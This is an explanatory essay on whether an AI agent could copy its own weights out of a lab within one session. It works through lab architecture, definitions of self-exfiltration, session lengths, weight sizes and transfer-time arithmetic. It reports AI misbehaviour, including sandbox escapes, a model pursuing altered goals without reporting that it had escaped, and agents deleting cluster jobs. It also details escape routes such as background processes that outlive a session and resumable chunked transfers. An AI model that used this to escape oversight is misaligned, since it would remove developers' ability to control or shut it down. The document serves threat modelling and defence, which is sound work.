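# Could an AI model copy its own weights out of a lab within one session?

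## What it would mean for a model to copy itself out in one session

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training. A language model turns text into numbers, does many layers of arithmetic on them using the weights, and turns the result back into text, so nearly everything it can do depends on the weights' values. On a disk, the weights are ordinary but very large files. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes the need to guard several terabytes. Anyone who has the files and enough of the right chips can run the model without the developer's involvement, and the developer can't turn that copy off. Copying the files also leaves the originals in place, so nothing goes missing.

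Developers now use their models as agents inside their own companies. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, issuing a command, reading the result and choosing the next command, sometimes for long periods without close supervision. Such an agent might copy its own weights, or those of a sibling model, to a machine its developer does not control, without permission. This is called self-exfiltration. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already classes it as an insider threat, alongside disloyal employees. According to ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, the code calls for companies to run background checks on staff who could access unreleased weights and to build sandboxes (closed computing environments) around models to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration.

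Whether an agent could copy its own weights out of a lab within a single session is a narrower question than whether it could do so at all. A session is one continuous run on a task, from the first instruction until the run ends, including any automatic summarising of the agent's context along the way.

### Where the weights sit

A developer keeps its weights in storage and loads working copies into inference servers, the machines that run the model and answer requests. Redwood Research's *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research* divides a typical system among three computers. The inference server holds the weights, while the agent's code runs on a separate execution server. A scaffold server repeatedly sends the conversation so far to the inference server, reads the reply and carries out any action it contains. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrusted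 AI systems under control, thinks these jobs will "almost surely" run on logically different computers, and probably on different physical machines.

So when an agent lists the files around it, it sees those on the execution server, which don't include its weights. The weights are on a separate machine, and only text passes between the two. The agent is in much the same position as someone using a chatbot in a browser, who receives the chatbot's answers but not its weights.

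"Not normally in reach" still allows for exceptions. Anthropic says it occasionally gives Mythos Preview relatively sensitive internal access, and an agent that works on a developer's infrastructure may have permissions that an agent fixing a web page lacks.

When a model breaks out of a sandbox, people often forget that its weights may be on a separate system. An early version of Mythos Preview broke out during testing, and dadaam's *The Myth, The Model, The Sandwich* relays a clarification from Anthropic that the sandbox was separate from the system hosting the weights. Participants in *but have the weights left the server*, a debate on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about the same issue after a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model left its test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. One participant argued that models hardly ever have any access to their weights, so the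 model would have had to move much further through OpenAI's own systems to reach them, which ought to set off more alarms than the escape did. The person who wrote the opening post still demanded proof, because OpenAI had failed to notice the escape for days. Both positions seem right. Stealing weights is a different and harder task than leaving a sandbox, but outsiders can seldom check whether a given company really keeps its servers separate.

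### What counts as self-exfiltration

The definition looks simple until one tries it on awkward cases.

Suppose an agent starts uploading its weights and its session ends with a third of the data sent. If the transfer continues by itself and finishes, an unauthorised copy is outside the lab. That is self-exfiltration by any sensible definition, though strictly it did not happen within one session. The case can still be grouped with single-session ones in an argument about whether sessions need to cooperate, because no later session had to take up the plan. But the extra hours matter a lot if the argument is about whether somebody would have stopped the transfer, since they give people more time to do so.

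A partial copy is usually a failure, because a model's layers work in sequence and a model missing a block of them generally produces nonsense. The fragment may still be useful to a thief who expects to get the rest later. A complete copy stored at lower precision counts as a success because it still runs, though perhaps a little worse than the original.

Copying out a smaller, related model also counts as self-exfiltration. Anthropic's description of the threat covers the weights of Mythos Preview "or potentially another model". This broad definition seems right, because the danger is a capable model running where nobody monitors it, whichever model it is. A smaller model takes less time to send but is less capable once it is running elsewhere.

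An unauthorised copy that runs inside the company does not count as a model copying itself out. Anthropic treats this as a separate danger, the "persistent rogue internal deployment", which could be a full copy of the model on the company's own chips or a program with privileged access to the existing model. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Agents could meet that definition without any weights leaving the company. METR judged that agents inside four leading developers plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not the means to make them highly robust. This does not show that those agents could have sent their weights out. An internal copy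 does not have to get past a limit on outgoing data, and its developer can still shut it down. It could still be a step towards an external copy, since Anthropic names weight exfiltration among the fast and damaging things a rogue internal copy might go on to do.

One participant in the LessWrong debate raised a stranger possibility, in which only the scaffold, the program that runs the agent's loop, leaves the lab. It would operate from an outside machine and use stolen credentials to send requests to the developer's own servers, where the weights remain. To an outsider, this might look just like an escaped AI. But it is not self-exfiltration either, because the developer would still be doing the computing and could stop it by cutting off access.

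If a model's weights are already public, there is nothing to exfiltrate. An agent built on such a model might set up a second copy on a rented server against its operator's wishes, which could be a serious problem, but the agent would be downloading a file that is available to anyone. Finding the chips and paying for them would still be difficult.

### Why a single session matters

Anthropic distinguishes two ways in which a model might be misaligned, meaning disposed to act against its developers' intentions. A coherently misaligned model is a broadly consistent agent with bad aims, which it may hide most of the time. A model with context-dependent misalignment behaves harmfully only in certain unusual situations and is otherwise what it seems to be. Audits are better at finding coherent misalignment because it appears in more situations. A model that misbehaves only in some rare context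 can pass almost any test because it really is well behaved outside that context.

However, context-dependent misalignment is triggered by text in one session, and other copies of the model running at the time have not received that text, so they behave as usual. To enlist them, the misaligned copy would have to send them either the trigger or a plan. Anthropic points out that automated monitors or employees read the available channels, such as committed code and internal messages. If such material reached hundreds of instances over a few days, the company expects that at least one person would come across it. Anthropic adds that the misalignment may not last through a very long session, because the model continues from a summary once the session exceeds the amount of text it can take in at once.

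A model whose character changes in only one session is therefore largely unable to cause harm that requires many coordinated sessions. Anthropic's main example is data poisoning, where a model slips examples into its successor's training data to give the successor bad aims. A single transcript cannot hold enough data for this, so the model would also have to do something else in that session, such as corrupt an internal tool that many other sessions use.

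Self-exfiltration has no such requirement. In a pilot report on sabotage by its earlier model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) rated each route to disaster by frequency (how often the model would have to misbehave) and complexity (how hard the hardest single action would be).

| Route to harm | Frequency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately poor work on safety research | High | Low |
| Poisoning the training data of future models | Moderate | Moderate |
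| Leaking confidential information | Low | Low |
| Self-exfiltration and operating outside | Low | High |
| Lasting unauthorised copy inside the company | Moderate | High |

The frequency is low because an attempt would start with a fairly small number of highly suspicious actions. Those actions fall in the period when staff can most easily intervene, so there are few chances to catch it. (In the 2026 assessment, "a fairly small number" became "a number", which may be only an editing change.) Anthropic concluded in 2025 that its evidence gave strong reassurance about harms that need long and reliable execution, but less about harms that one-off actions could cause. Leaks could also happen within one session, and Anthropic conceded that its methods for assessing alignment were "far from being able to decisively rule out" rare misbehaviour of that kind.

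Nobody can call a copy back, either, so catching a later attempt is little help if an earlier one worked. According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report relies on repetition in its argument about reversible harms. A model would try several times, monitoring would cover some of the attempts, and staff would detect at least one and fix the problem. Anthropic makes a separate argument about irreversible harms, and names self-exfiltration and rogue internal deployment as the likely routes to them.

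A model that copied itself out in one session would not need to coordinate with other sessions, but it would still face the technical obstacles. The task is rated high for complexity, and a session that can't rely on others has to do all its own reconnaissance. Anthropic thinks that leaking weights undetected would take considerable planning and knowledge of its systems, and that a first attempt might well fail where monitors could detect it.

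It is also unclear how rare the dangerous context would be. Anthropic is reassured by its view that an odd trigger would seldom coincide with a good opportunity. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the opportunity itself might be the trigger, since the model might become dangerous when it is confident that it is not being tested or has the leverage to gain a great deal. Anthropic accepts that the two may be somewhat correlated. A model could also try to copy weights without any change in its character. Anthropic thinks the most likely cause of an attempt would be an especially egregious workaround, in which an agent stuck on a long and difficult task copies a model elsewhere to help finish the job.

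### Four conditions

For a usable copy to leave within one session, four things have to be true together:

1. The agent can read the weights, from its own workspace or from some machine it can reach.
2. A route exists from there to a machine outside the developer's control.
3. Enough data can travel along that route before the session ends.
4. Nobody, and no automatic safeguard, stops the transfer before it is complete.

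The condition on data comes down to a line of arithmetic. Let *S* be the size of the weights, *C* the compression ratio (original size divided by compressed size), *R* the rate at which data can leave, and *T* the time available for sending. The copy gets out only if

*S* / *C* ≤ *R* × *T*.

*T* is shorter than the session, because the agent first has to find the weights, reach them and prepare them.

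To prevent the copy, a developer needs to block only one of the four conditions. The conditions affect one another. A cap on the outgoing rate lengthens the transfer and gives monitors more time, which is why Anthropic describes its own cap as making a theft both slower and easier to detect. Evidence about one condition is easily mistaken for evidence about the rest. A sandbox escape is evidence about the route out, but very little evidence about whether the agent could have read the weights. When researchers leave a mock weights file in the agent's workspace, they give it the access that would be hardest to get, so the experiment doesn't test whether it could get that access.

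A model that escaped would still have to survive outside the lab, and Anthropic's rating of high complexity covers both steps. To run, the copy needs a large amount of computing power, which it has to buy or steal. In 2025 Anthropic expected that an escaped model would struggle to deal with a computing provider and a source of funds without arousing suspicion. In April 2026 it still thought that sustaining such an operation undetected was near or beyond the limits of Mythos Preview, though it has built more capable models since.

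The copy might also refuse to cooperate. If an unusual context led the model to escape, the same weights would return to their ordinary character in a fresh context, so Anthropic thinks something would have to induce the newly independent model to cooperate. This seems to be a weak obstacle. When Anthropic tested Opus 4 in a simulation where it ran on an outside server with altered instructions, the model was very likely to pursue the goals in those instructions and seemed unlikely to report that it had escaped.

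A copy that never runs itself can still do damage. As Anthropic notes, it would probably be stored on a machine less secure than the developer's, where other people could steal it, and some of them might have the chips and money that the model lacked.

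## How long agent sessions last and what can outlast them

The time available for sending, *T* in the inequality above, depends first on how long an agent keeps running. The best-known figures about AI and time are METR's "time horizons". A time horizon is the length of task that an agent can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states explicitly that the horizon is not how long agents can act autonomously.

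To calculate an agent's 50% horizon, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. The calculation doesn't use the agent's own running time. METR doesn't publish that figure because it varies so much with the set-up, and says only that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

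An agent can work for much longer than its 50% horizon. In late 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said that Claude could work on its own for more than 30 hours, building an entire chat application in the style of Slack. METR's 50% horizon for that model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was 1 hour 53 minutes. Both figures can be right because a long run can consist of many short pieces, and METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

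The horizon does help estimate how much of a session would go to finding and preparing the weights. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed some tasks that take skilled people roughly 16 hours. An agent four times as fast as a person would need four hours for such a task. If the task were preparing to steal the weights, those four hours would pass before any data left the lab.

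These numbers are rough. METR considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it was then using. Its 12-hour estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the growth rate hardly changes under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

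*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), which reports METR's newest results, adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Stealing weights would take both kinds of ability. An agent can easily check whether a file has arrived, but it has to judge whether somebody is likely to notice the transfer, and it can't safely find out by trying.

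Developers' internal figures are lower still. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents in October completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The rate was 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models, the work closest to the weights. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents are 80% reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, compared with 4 hours for Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. Copying weights out would be a messy job in a real company's systems, so the internal figures are probably the better guide to whether a first attempt would work, but they don't limit how long an agent could keep trying.

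### How long agents have run

In an April 2026 risk assessment, Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview was often used for "hour-long or day-long tasks". This may well mean that the model ran for that long, but it could instead mean that a human specialist would need that long, since Anthropic describes tasks that way elsewhere in the assessment.

Anthropic's advice to users of a later model, Claude Fable 5, distinguishes the time a task would take a person from the time the agent runs. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's developer account, which suggested that users choose a job they would expect to take a week, turn on auto mode (in which the agent doesn't ask for approval at every step), and "check back in the morning". The agent would then do a week of human work overnight, which fits METR's remark about speed.

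Longer runs exist, but most of them are the work of teams.

| Project | Running time | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Slack-style chat application (2025) | More than 30 hours | Apparently one |
| First formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem (September 2026) | 11 days | Dozens |
| Second formalisation of the theorem (November 2026) | 28.7 hours | 1,000 |
| Prototype of an operating system (November 2026) | 8 days | More than 1,000 |

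The most striking case of continuous work is the operating system project. Punto Informatico's *Claude Fable 5.2 progetta un sistema operativo completo* reports that an engineer gave Fable 5.2 the task and an empty folder, and that the agents it coordinated wrote, tested and revised code for eight days without a break.

The second Fermat project took 28.7 hours, but not every agent had to work that long. The project formalised a proof of Fermat's theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes one lead agent and 999 helpers, each helper with its own virtual machine. In the first ten minutes the lead set up a shared database for assignments, plans, notes and finished work. Late in the project,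 with almost everything else proved, it sent about 750 helpers to the hardest remaining part, so it was probably at work for most of the project. The helpers didn't have to be, since one could in principle stop and another could pick up its subtask using the plans and notes in the database.

A team like this is a collection of sessions, so its total running time doesn't show how long any one of them lasted. But the team does weaken a limit described earlier, which is that a model whose behaviour has changed in a single session has trouble enlisting other copies. A lead agent's job is to write instructions for hundreds of copies. Monitors can still read those instructions, but one agent directing others would no longer look odd in itself.

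### What interrupts a session

Automatic summarising can erase the details of a plan, but it happens when a session reaches a text limit, however long that takes. An agent that starts a long program and checks on it every hour produces very little text, so it could wait for days without coming near the limit. Summarising the conversation also doesn't affect a program that is already running.

Other interruptions do depend on time. The user may close the session, or the system may stop it after a fixed period. METR's test runs, for example, end at a limit on time or on tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Infrastructure failures can also interrupt a session. METR estimates that the roughly 1,000 runs in one of its evaluations should take about a day, but it often has to restart some after such failures. A crash may only pause an agent, though. By June 2025, according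 to t3n's *Das Claude-Kollektiv*, Anthropic had built ways for its research agents to resume after an error, because a small fault could throw an agent completely off course.

Credentials also expire. Anthropic requires privileged cloud identities, the accounts that can reach its more sensitive resources, to authenticate again every hour. The stated purpose is to limit how long a thief could use stolen credentials. This is a sensible precaution against an outsider, but its effect on an agent working under a legitimate identity depends on how renewal works. If a person has to take part in each renewal, somebody has an hourly chance to notice that something is wrong, but if software renews the credential for as long as the task lasts, the rule may hardly affect the agent.

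Some systems check a credential only when a transfer begins. Others check it at every request, so a copy that outlasts the credential would fail partway through. Even then, the credential's expiry limits only access to the protected resource. Once the agent has read the data, the time it takes to leave depends on the network.

### What keeps running afterwards

On an ordinary computer, a program can start a background process, which is a second program that keeps running after the first one closes. The computer can also run a scheduled job at a set time, whether or not anyone is logged in. Neither needs a language model once it is set up, and either can copy a file.

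Leaving programs running is also a normal part of an agent's work. In OpenAI's list of research tasks, its agents succeeded 35% of the time at launching training runs and 79% of the time at monitoring them. A training run usually continues long after the command that started it, so it needs to keep going when the agent's session closes. At Anthropic, Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on the company's computing cluster. There was no sign of an attempt to escape, but the deletions show that some agents have power over programs running outside their own sessions.

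An agent can also leave something for a later session to find, such as a file, a change to shared code or an internal message. This is less dependable, since employees or monitors may read it first. A weakness in the company's defences could last longer and attract less attention. Anthropic thinks it possible, though unlikely, that Mythos Preview could leave a permanent vulnerability by working round a security restriction to finish a task. The model would not need to have planned to use it later.

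All this bears on a natural assumption, that a transfer can last no longer than the session that started it. Let *L* be the length of the session and *P* the time the agent spends finding, reaching and preparing the weights. Let *D* be the time from the start of the transfer until something other than the end of the session stops it, such as a crash, an expired credential, a safeguard or a person. If the copying program dies with the session, then

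*T* = min(*L* − *P*, *D*).

An agent that spends three hours of an eight-hour session on preparation has at most five hours left for sending. But if the program keeps running after the session ends, *T* = *D*, and *L* drops out. The agent only needs to finish preparing before the session ends. If nobody notices the program for two days, it has two days to send the weights.

An agent can monitor a transfer only while its session lasts, but the copying can continue afterward if the programs the agent started keep running. Once the agent is gone, a broken connection or a refused credential will end the transfer unless the program can recover by itself. Programs that copy large files often can, so an unattended transfer is less reliable but still possible.

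A developer has some control over whether processes an agent starts can outlast its session. If the developer runs each agent in a temporary environment and deletes that environment at the end, everything inside stops, but jobs the agent has started on other machines are unaffected. Anthropic does not intend its training and evaluation sandboxes to have general access to its cluster, so the assumption that nothing outlasts the session should hold fairly well there if the sandboxes are set up correctly. That assumption is much less reliable for an agent whose work includes starting jobs on company infrastructure, which is also the kind of agent most likely to have a route to the weights.

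### Three reference windows

The calculations below use *T* values of one hour, eight hours and three days. They treat the whole window as sending time, which favours the model.

Anthropic's privileged identities must authenticate again every hour (3,600 seconds). The one-hour figure represents a transfer that depends on such an identity and fails when the agent can't renew it. One hour is also the shorter of the two task lengths that Anthropic mentions for Mythos Preview, if those are running times.

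The eight-hour window (28,800 seconds) represents a run that a user starts in the evening and checks the next morning, as Anthropic advised users of Fable 5 to do. It is the closest of the three windows to ordinary use of a single agent, and it doesn't require any program to keep running after the session ends.

The three-day window (259,200 seconds) is deliberately generous. It is more than twice the 30 hours that Anthropic reported for Claude in 2025, and well short of the eight and eleven days that teams of agents have worked. None of these runs shows a single agent working for three days. The window allows for a year of progress since the 30-hour run. It also covers a copying program that keeps running after its session ends, such as one that starts on a Friday evening and goes unnoticed until Monday.

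## Calculations of weight size and transfer time

Whether enough data can leave in time is the easiest of the four conditions to work out from outside a lab, because it depends on little more than the size of the files and the speed of the connection. The size depends on how many weights the model has, which people in the field call its number of parameters, and on how many bits the computer uses to store each one. If *N* is the number of parameters and *b* the number of bits for each, the size in bytes is

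*S* = *N* × *b* / 8,

because a byte is eight bits. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 TB (terabytes, or trillions of bytes) at 16 bits, 1 TB at 8 bits and 0.5 TB at 4 bits.

The same model can therefore exist in several sizes inside one company. Developers commonly train a model at 16 bits and then run it at lower precision, which needs less memory and fewer chips. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) cites earlier work reporting that models in service are commonly a half or a quarter of their full size. An agent trying to send its weights out would do best to send the smallest version that still works well, which is likely the one already running on the inference servers.

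### Published and undisclosed sizes

Models whose weights anyone can download offer a check on the formula. Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral released in October 2026, has about 1.05 trillion parameters. Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) gives its size as just over 1 TB at 8 bits and about 610 GB at 4 bits. The 8-bit size matches the formula. The 4-bit size is somewhat larger than the predicted 525 GB and works out at about 4.6 bits per parameter. Part of the difference comes from the 4-bit format that Mistral used. NVIDIA explains that this format also stores 8-bit scaling factors for small blocks of weights.

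Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is larger. Its documentation, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters at 4 bits, for which the formula gives 1.4 TB. The published files come to 1.56 TB. At 16 bits the model would take up about 5.56 TB, according to Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. Moonshot trained K3 to work at 4 bits during the later stages of training, so the 4-bit files are the version it meant people to use, and a thief would lose nothing by leaving the 16-bit version behind. Wallstreetcn puts the total data that a training system has to manage at tens of terabytes, but a thief could leave most of this behind too, because it is working data that nobody needs to run the finished model.

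An agent copying either model would have to send the full set of weight files, even though neither model uses all of its weights at once. Both consist largely of "experts", blocks of weights that the model switches on as needed. For each token, Mistral Large 4 uses about 52 billion of its 1.05 trillion parameters and K3 about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion. But the active weights change from token to token, and, as Spider's Web points out, the rest have to be available too.

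Companies generally don't disclose the size of the weights they keep private. The closest to an official figure is Anthropic's phrase "multi-terabyte model weights", given without a parameter count or precision. Two terabytes would hold about two trillion parameters at 8 bits each, or one trillion at 16 bits.

Outside estimates of a frontier model's size differ by a factor of ten. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues assume about 1 TB in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*. Brown and colleagues assume 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits for a model like GPT-4, or 3.6 TB. A commenter on the post by Rinberg and colleagues suggested a range of 1 to 10 TB, based partly on Elon Musk's statements that Grok 3 and Grok 4 had three trillion parameters and that Grok 5 would have six trillion. Some of this disagreement is about precision, since a model with six trillion parameters takes up 3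 TB at 4 bits and 12 TB at 16 bits.

The calculations below mostly use weight sizes of 1 TB and 5 TB. The first is close to the size of Mistral Large 4 at 8 bits, and the second is a guess at what "multi-terabyte" might mean. Transfer time is proportional to size, so 10 TB would take twice as long as 5 TB.

### From size to time

The time a transfer takes is the size of the data divided by the rate at which it travels. The only trap is in the units, because people usually give file sizes in bytes and network speeds in bits per second. With *S* in bytes and *R* in bits per second, the time *t* in seconds is

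*t* = 8 × *S* / *R*.

One terabyte is eight trillion bits, so transferring it at 1 Gbit/s (a billion bits per second) takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. Failing to convert bytes to bits would give about 17 minutes, an error large enough to put a transfer in the wrong reference window.

| Outgoing rate | 1 TB | 5 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 80 seconds | 6.7 minutes |
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 1.1 hours |
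| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 11 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 4.6 days |
| 100 GB a day (about 9.3 Mbit/s) | 10 days | 50 days |

The bottom row, 100 GB a day, is a cap rather than a cable speed. Rinberg and colleagues use it as an example of a limit that would hold even if an attacker completely controlled the machine behind it.

Real transfers are slower than this, since the table assumes that the data fills the whole connection from start to finish. ESnet, the US Department of Energy's network for scientific research, advises scientists moving large datasets to allow 20 minutes for a terabyte at 10 Gbit/s, 3 hours at 1 Gbit/s and 30 hours at 100 Mbit/s (*Network Requirements and Expectations*). These times are 35 to 50 per cent longer than the ideal ones. ESnet's slides from 2010 give the same figures, with the explanation that they leave some headroom for other users.

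People who haven't tuned their systems may get much slower transfers. *Researchers transfer 65 terabytes of data in under just 100 minutes* (2014), a news report about a demonstration at a supercomputing conference, mentions that moving 65 TB between two sites over a 10 Gbit/s connection typically took two days. That is an average of about 3 Gbit/s, less than a third of the connection's nominal capacity.

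### The slowest rate that still finishes

A developer deciding how much data to let out needs the calculation the other way round. For a given amount of time *T*, the copy can finish only if the average rate is at least

*R*ₘᵢₙ = 8 × *S* / *T*.

Applied to the one-hour, eight-hour and three-day windows, this gives the following break-even rates.

| Size of the files | 1 hour | 8 hours | 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
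| 0.61 TB (Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits) | 1.36 Gbit/s | 169 Mbit/s | 19 Mbit/s |
| 1 TB | 2.22 Gbit/s | 278 Mbit/s | 31 Mbit/s |
| 1.56 TB (Kimi K3 as published) | 3.47 Gbit/s | 433 Mbit/s | 48 Mbit/s |
| 5 TB | 11.1 Gbit/s | 1.39 Gbit/s | 154 Mbit/s |
| 10 TB | 22.2 Gbit/s | 2.78 Gbit/s | 309 Mbit/s |

ESnet's *Data Transfer Rates*, a planning table for network engineers, matches the rates calculated here for transferring 1 TB in one hour and in eight hours. If the network limited outbound traffic to less than 278 Mbit/s, even a highly skilled agent could not copy 1 TB out in eight hours.

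To finish within an overnight run, the transfer would need a rate of 278 Mbit/s, which many home broadband connections can reach for downloads. Over three days, the required rate drops to 31 Mbit/s, equivalent to about six high-definition video streams at Brown and colleagues' figure of 5 Mbit/s each.

The required rate is about 16 times higher for the largest file in the table than for the smallest, and 72 times higher for a one-hour transfer than for a three-day one. How long a transfer could run before something stopped it therefore matters more than the size of closed models, which outsiders argue about. Compressing the weights first would reduce every rate in the table in proportion to the compression ratio.

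In the earlier example, preparation takes three of the eight hours, so a 1 TB copy would need an average of 444 Mbit/s over the remaining five. A connection that was idle for half of that time would have to run at twice that rate for the other half.

### Writing the weights out as text

A developer that sells access to a model has to let the model's text output leave, but this output is too small to carry the weights out in one session. If an agent writes 100 tokens a second and each token is 4 bytes long, roughly the length of a token in English, it produces 400 bytes a second. At that rate, 1 TB would take 2.5 billion seconds, or about 79 years. In an eight-hour session, the agent would produce 11.5 MB, about 1/87,000 of 1 TB.

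This estimate understates the time. NVIDIA's published results for Mistral Large 3, the predecessor of Mistral Large 4, are for 40 tokens a second per user, and at that speed the transfer would take 198 years. The estimate also assumes 4 bytes per token, which is more than a token can carry. K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, so each token carries at most log₂(160,000) ≈ 17.3 bits, or a little over 2 bytes. Rinberg and colleagues also use 2 bytes per token. At 40 tokens a second and 2 bytes per token, the agent would need almost 400 years.

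A model also can't recite its weights from memory, because it uses them to produce text but can't look up their values. It would have to read the weight files and repeat their contents. At 4 bytes per token, 1 TB is 250 billion tokens. K3's context holds about a million tokens, so it would fill about 250,000 times, and one copying error in the wrong place could corrupt the file.

More agents would shorten the transfer, but not by enough. If all 1,000 agents in the second Fermat project had only written out weights, at 100 tokens a second each, they would have needed 29 days to write 1 TB, while the project took 28.7 hours.

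Rinberg and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models together write about 1 TB of text a day, which is also the size they assume for one model's weights. The estimate should probably be higher because it contains an arithmetic error. It starts from a trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and converts these to 500 GB at 2 bytes a token. The correct figure is 2 TB. The remaining steps assume that half of the tokens are output and that OpenAI produces four times as much as OpenRouter, which brings the total to 4 TB a day. An attacker who controlled a large share of this text could therefore move as much data as one model's weights in days or weeks, but one agent in one session controls almost none of it.

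Copying the weights in one session therefore requires a connection that can transfer files. The agent's own speed then hardly matters, because the agent only writes a short command and an ordinary program moves the data as fast as the machines and network allow.

### What the simple formula omits

On its way out, the data has to come off a storage system, cross at least one network and go into storage again at the far end. The slowest of these stages sets the pace, so the *R* in the formula is really

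*R* = min(*R*ₛₜₒᵣₐ𝓰ₑ, *R*ₙₑₜwₒᵣₖ, *R*ᵣₑcₑᵢᵥₑᵣ).

Storage used to be a serious constraint. ESnet's 2010 slides raise disk speed as a possible limit on their estimate of 3 hours at 1 Gbit/s, and put the time to load 1 TB onto a portable USB disk at 15 to 40 hours. Disks can still slow transfers, and Jisc's *Supporting large scale data transfers on the Janet Network*, guidance for users of the British research network, lists poor disk performance as one possible cause of disappointing transfers. But the speeds required are modest by current standards. ESnet's *Data Expectations* (2026) calculates that storage must deliver 277.8 MB a second to move 1 TB an hour, and 2.8 GB a second to move 10 TB an hour. A single good solid-state drive can read several gigabytes a second. AI developers also have a reason to make weights quick to read, because they must load them every time they start an inference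 server.

The network can run well below its rated speed. Data travels in small packets, and when some are lost, TCP, the most common set of rules for sending data, slows the transfer down. According to ESnet's *Using High Performance Networks*, even a very small amount of packet loss greatly reduces performance. The effect is worse over long distances because the sender waits longer to learn what has arrived. A scientist with a slow transfer can ask network engineers at both ends for help, but an agent stealing weights could hardly do so.

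Large models are split into many pieces, which makes little difference to an agent copying the weights from disk but makes copying them from the memory of running servers harder. The published copy of K3 comes in 96 files, most of them about 17 GB, and a program can send these one after another or several at once. In memory, the weights are spread across several chips. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* notes that every example in that model's documentation runs on eight graphics processors, and Wallstreetcn calculates that K3 at 16 bits would fill about 70 chips with 80 GB of memory each. An agent that could read only one of these chips would have a fragment of the weights. It would need access to every chip holding one complete copy of the model, and would then have to fit the pieces together in the right order. Sending from several machines at once can raise the total rate, but only until they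 fill whatever connection they share.

The receiving machine's connection also limits the transfer. At 100 Mbit/s, 1 TB takes at least 22 hours, however fast the lab's network is. Storage is less of a problem, since 1 TB fits on a consumer hard drive. A thief would not necessarily need a data centre to get some use out of a model this size, either. According to Spider's Web, staff at Hugging Face, the site that hosts the files, ran Mistral Large 4 on a single Apple computer with 512 GB of memory, at about 15 tokens a second. They must have used one of the heavily compressed versions made by volunteers, since the official 4-bit files don't fit in that much memory. Spider's Web puts the smallest of these versions at 298 GB. Lautier cautions in *Mistral Large 4* that nobody has published a measurement of what the model loses at these sizes. A copy running at this speed would also be slow for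 long agentic work.

Interruptions matter most when a program has to begin again from nothing. Suppose that a copy needs a time *t* without a break and that the connection fails at random, on average *λ* times an hour. If every failure sends the program back to the start, the expected time to finish is

(*e*^(*λt*) − 1) / *λ*.

If an eight-hour copy has to restart from the beginning after each failure, and the connection fails once every eight hours on average, the expected time is nearly 14 hours, well outside the overnight window. If the program instead sends 96 equal files, keeps track of which ones it has sent, and repeats only the one that was in progress, the expected time is about eight hours and three minutes. Both figures ignore the time needed to reconnect.

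None of these complications changes the result much on a fast connection. In the 2014 demonstration, a team from Argonne National Laboratory and the storage company DataDirect Networks moved 65 TB from Ottawa to New Orleans in under 100 minutes. They used a 100 Gbit/s connection and sustained more than 85 Gbit/s between storage systems at the two ends. At that rate, 5 TB would take less than eight minutes. The team had specialist equipment and help from several network companies, so the rate is close to a best case, but the demonstration is also twelve years old. ESnet's *Data Transfer Scorecard* now gives an expected rate of 4.2 petabytes (4,200 TB) a day for machines with 400 Gbit/s connections.

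The untuned 10 Gbit/s connection is a fairer test because it allows for slow disks, lost packets and a transfer made without anyone's help. Such a connection typically reached 3 Gbit/s in 2014. At that speed, 1 TB takes about 44 minutes, 5 TB takes 3.7 hours and 10 TB takes 7.4 hours. Weights of any size in the outside estimates could therefore be transferred overnight, and the smallest within an hour.

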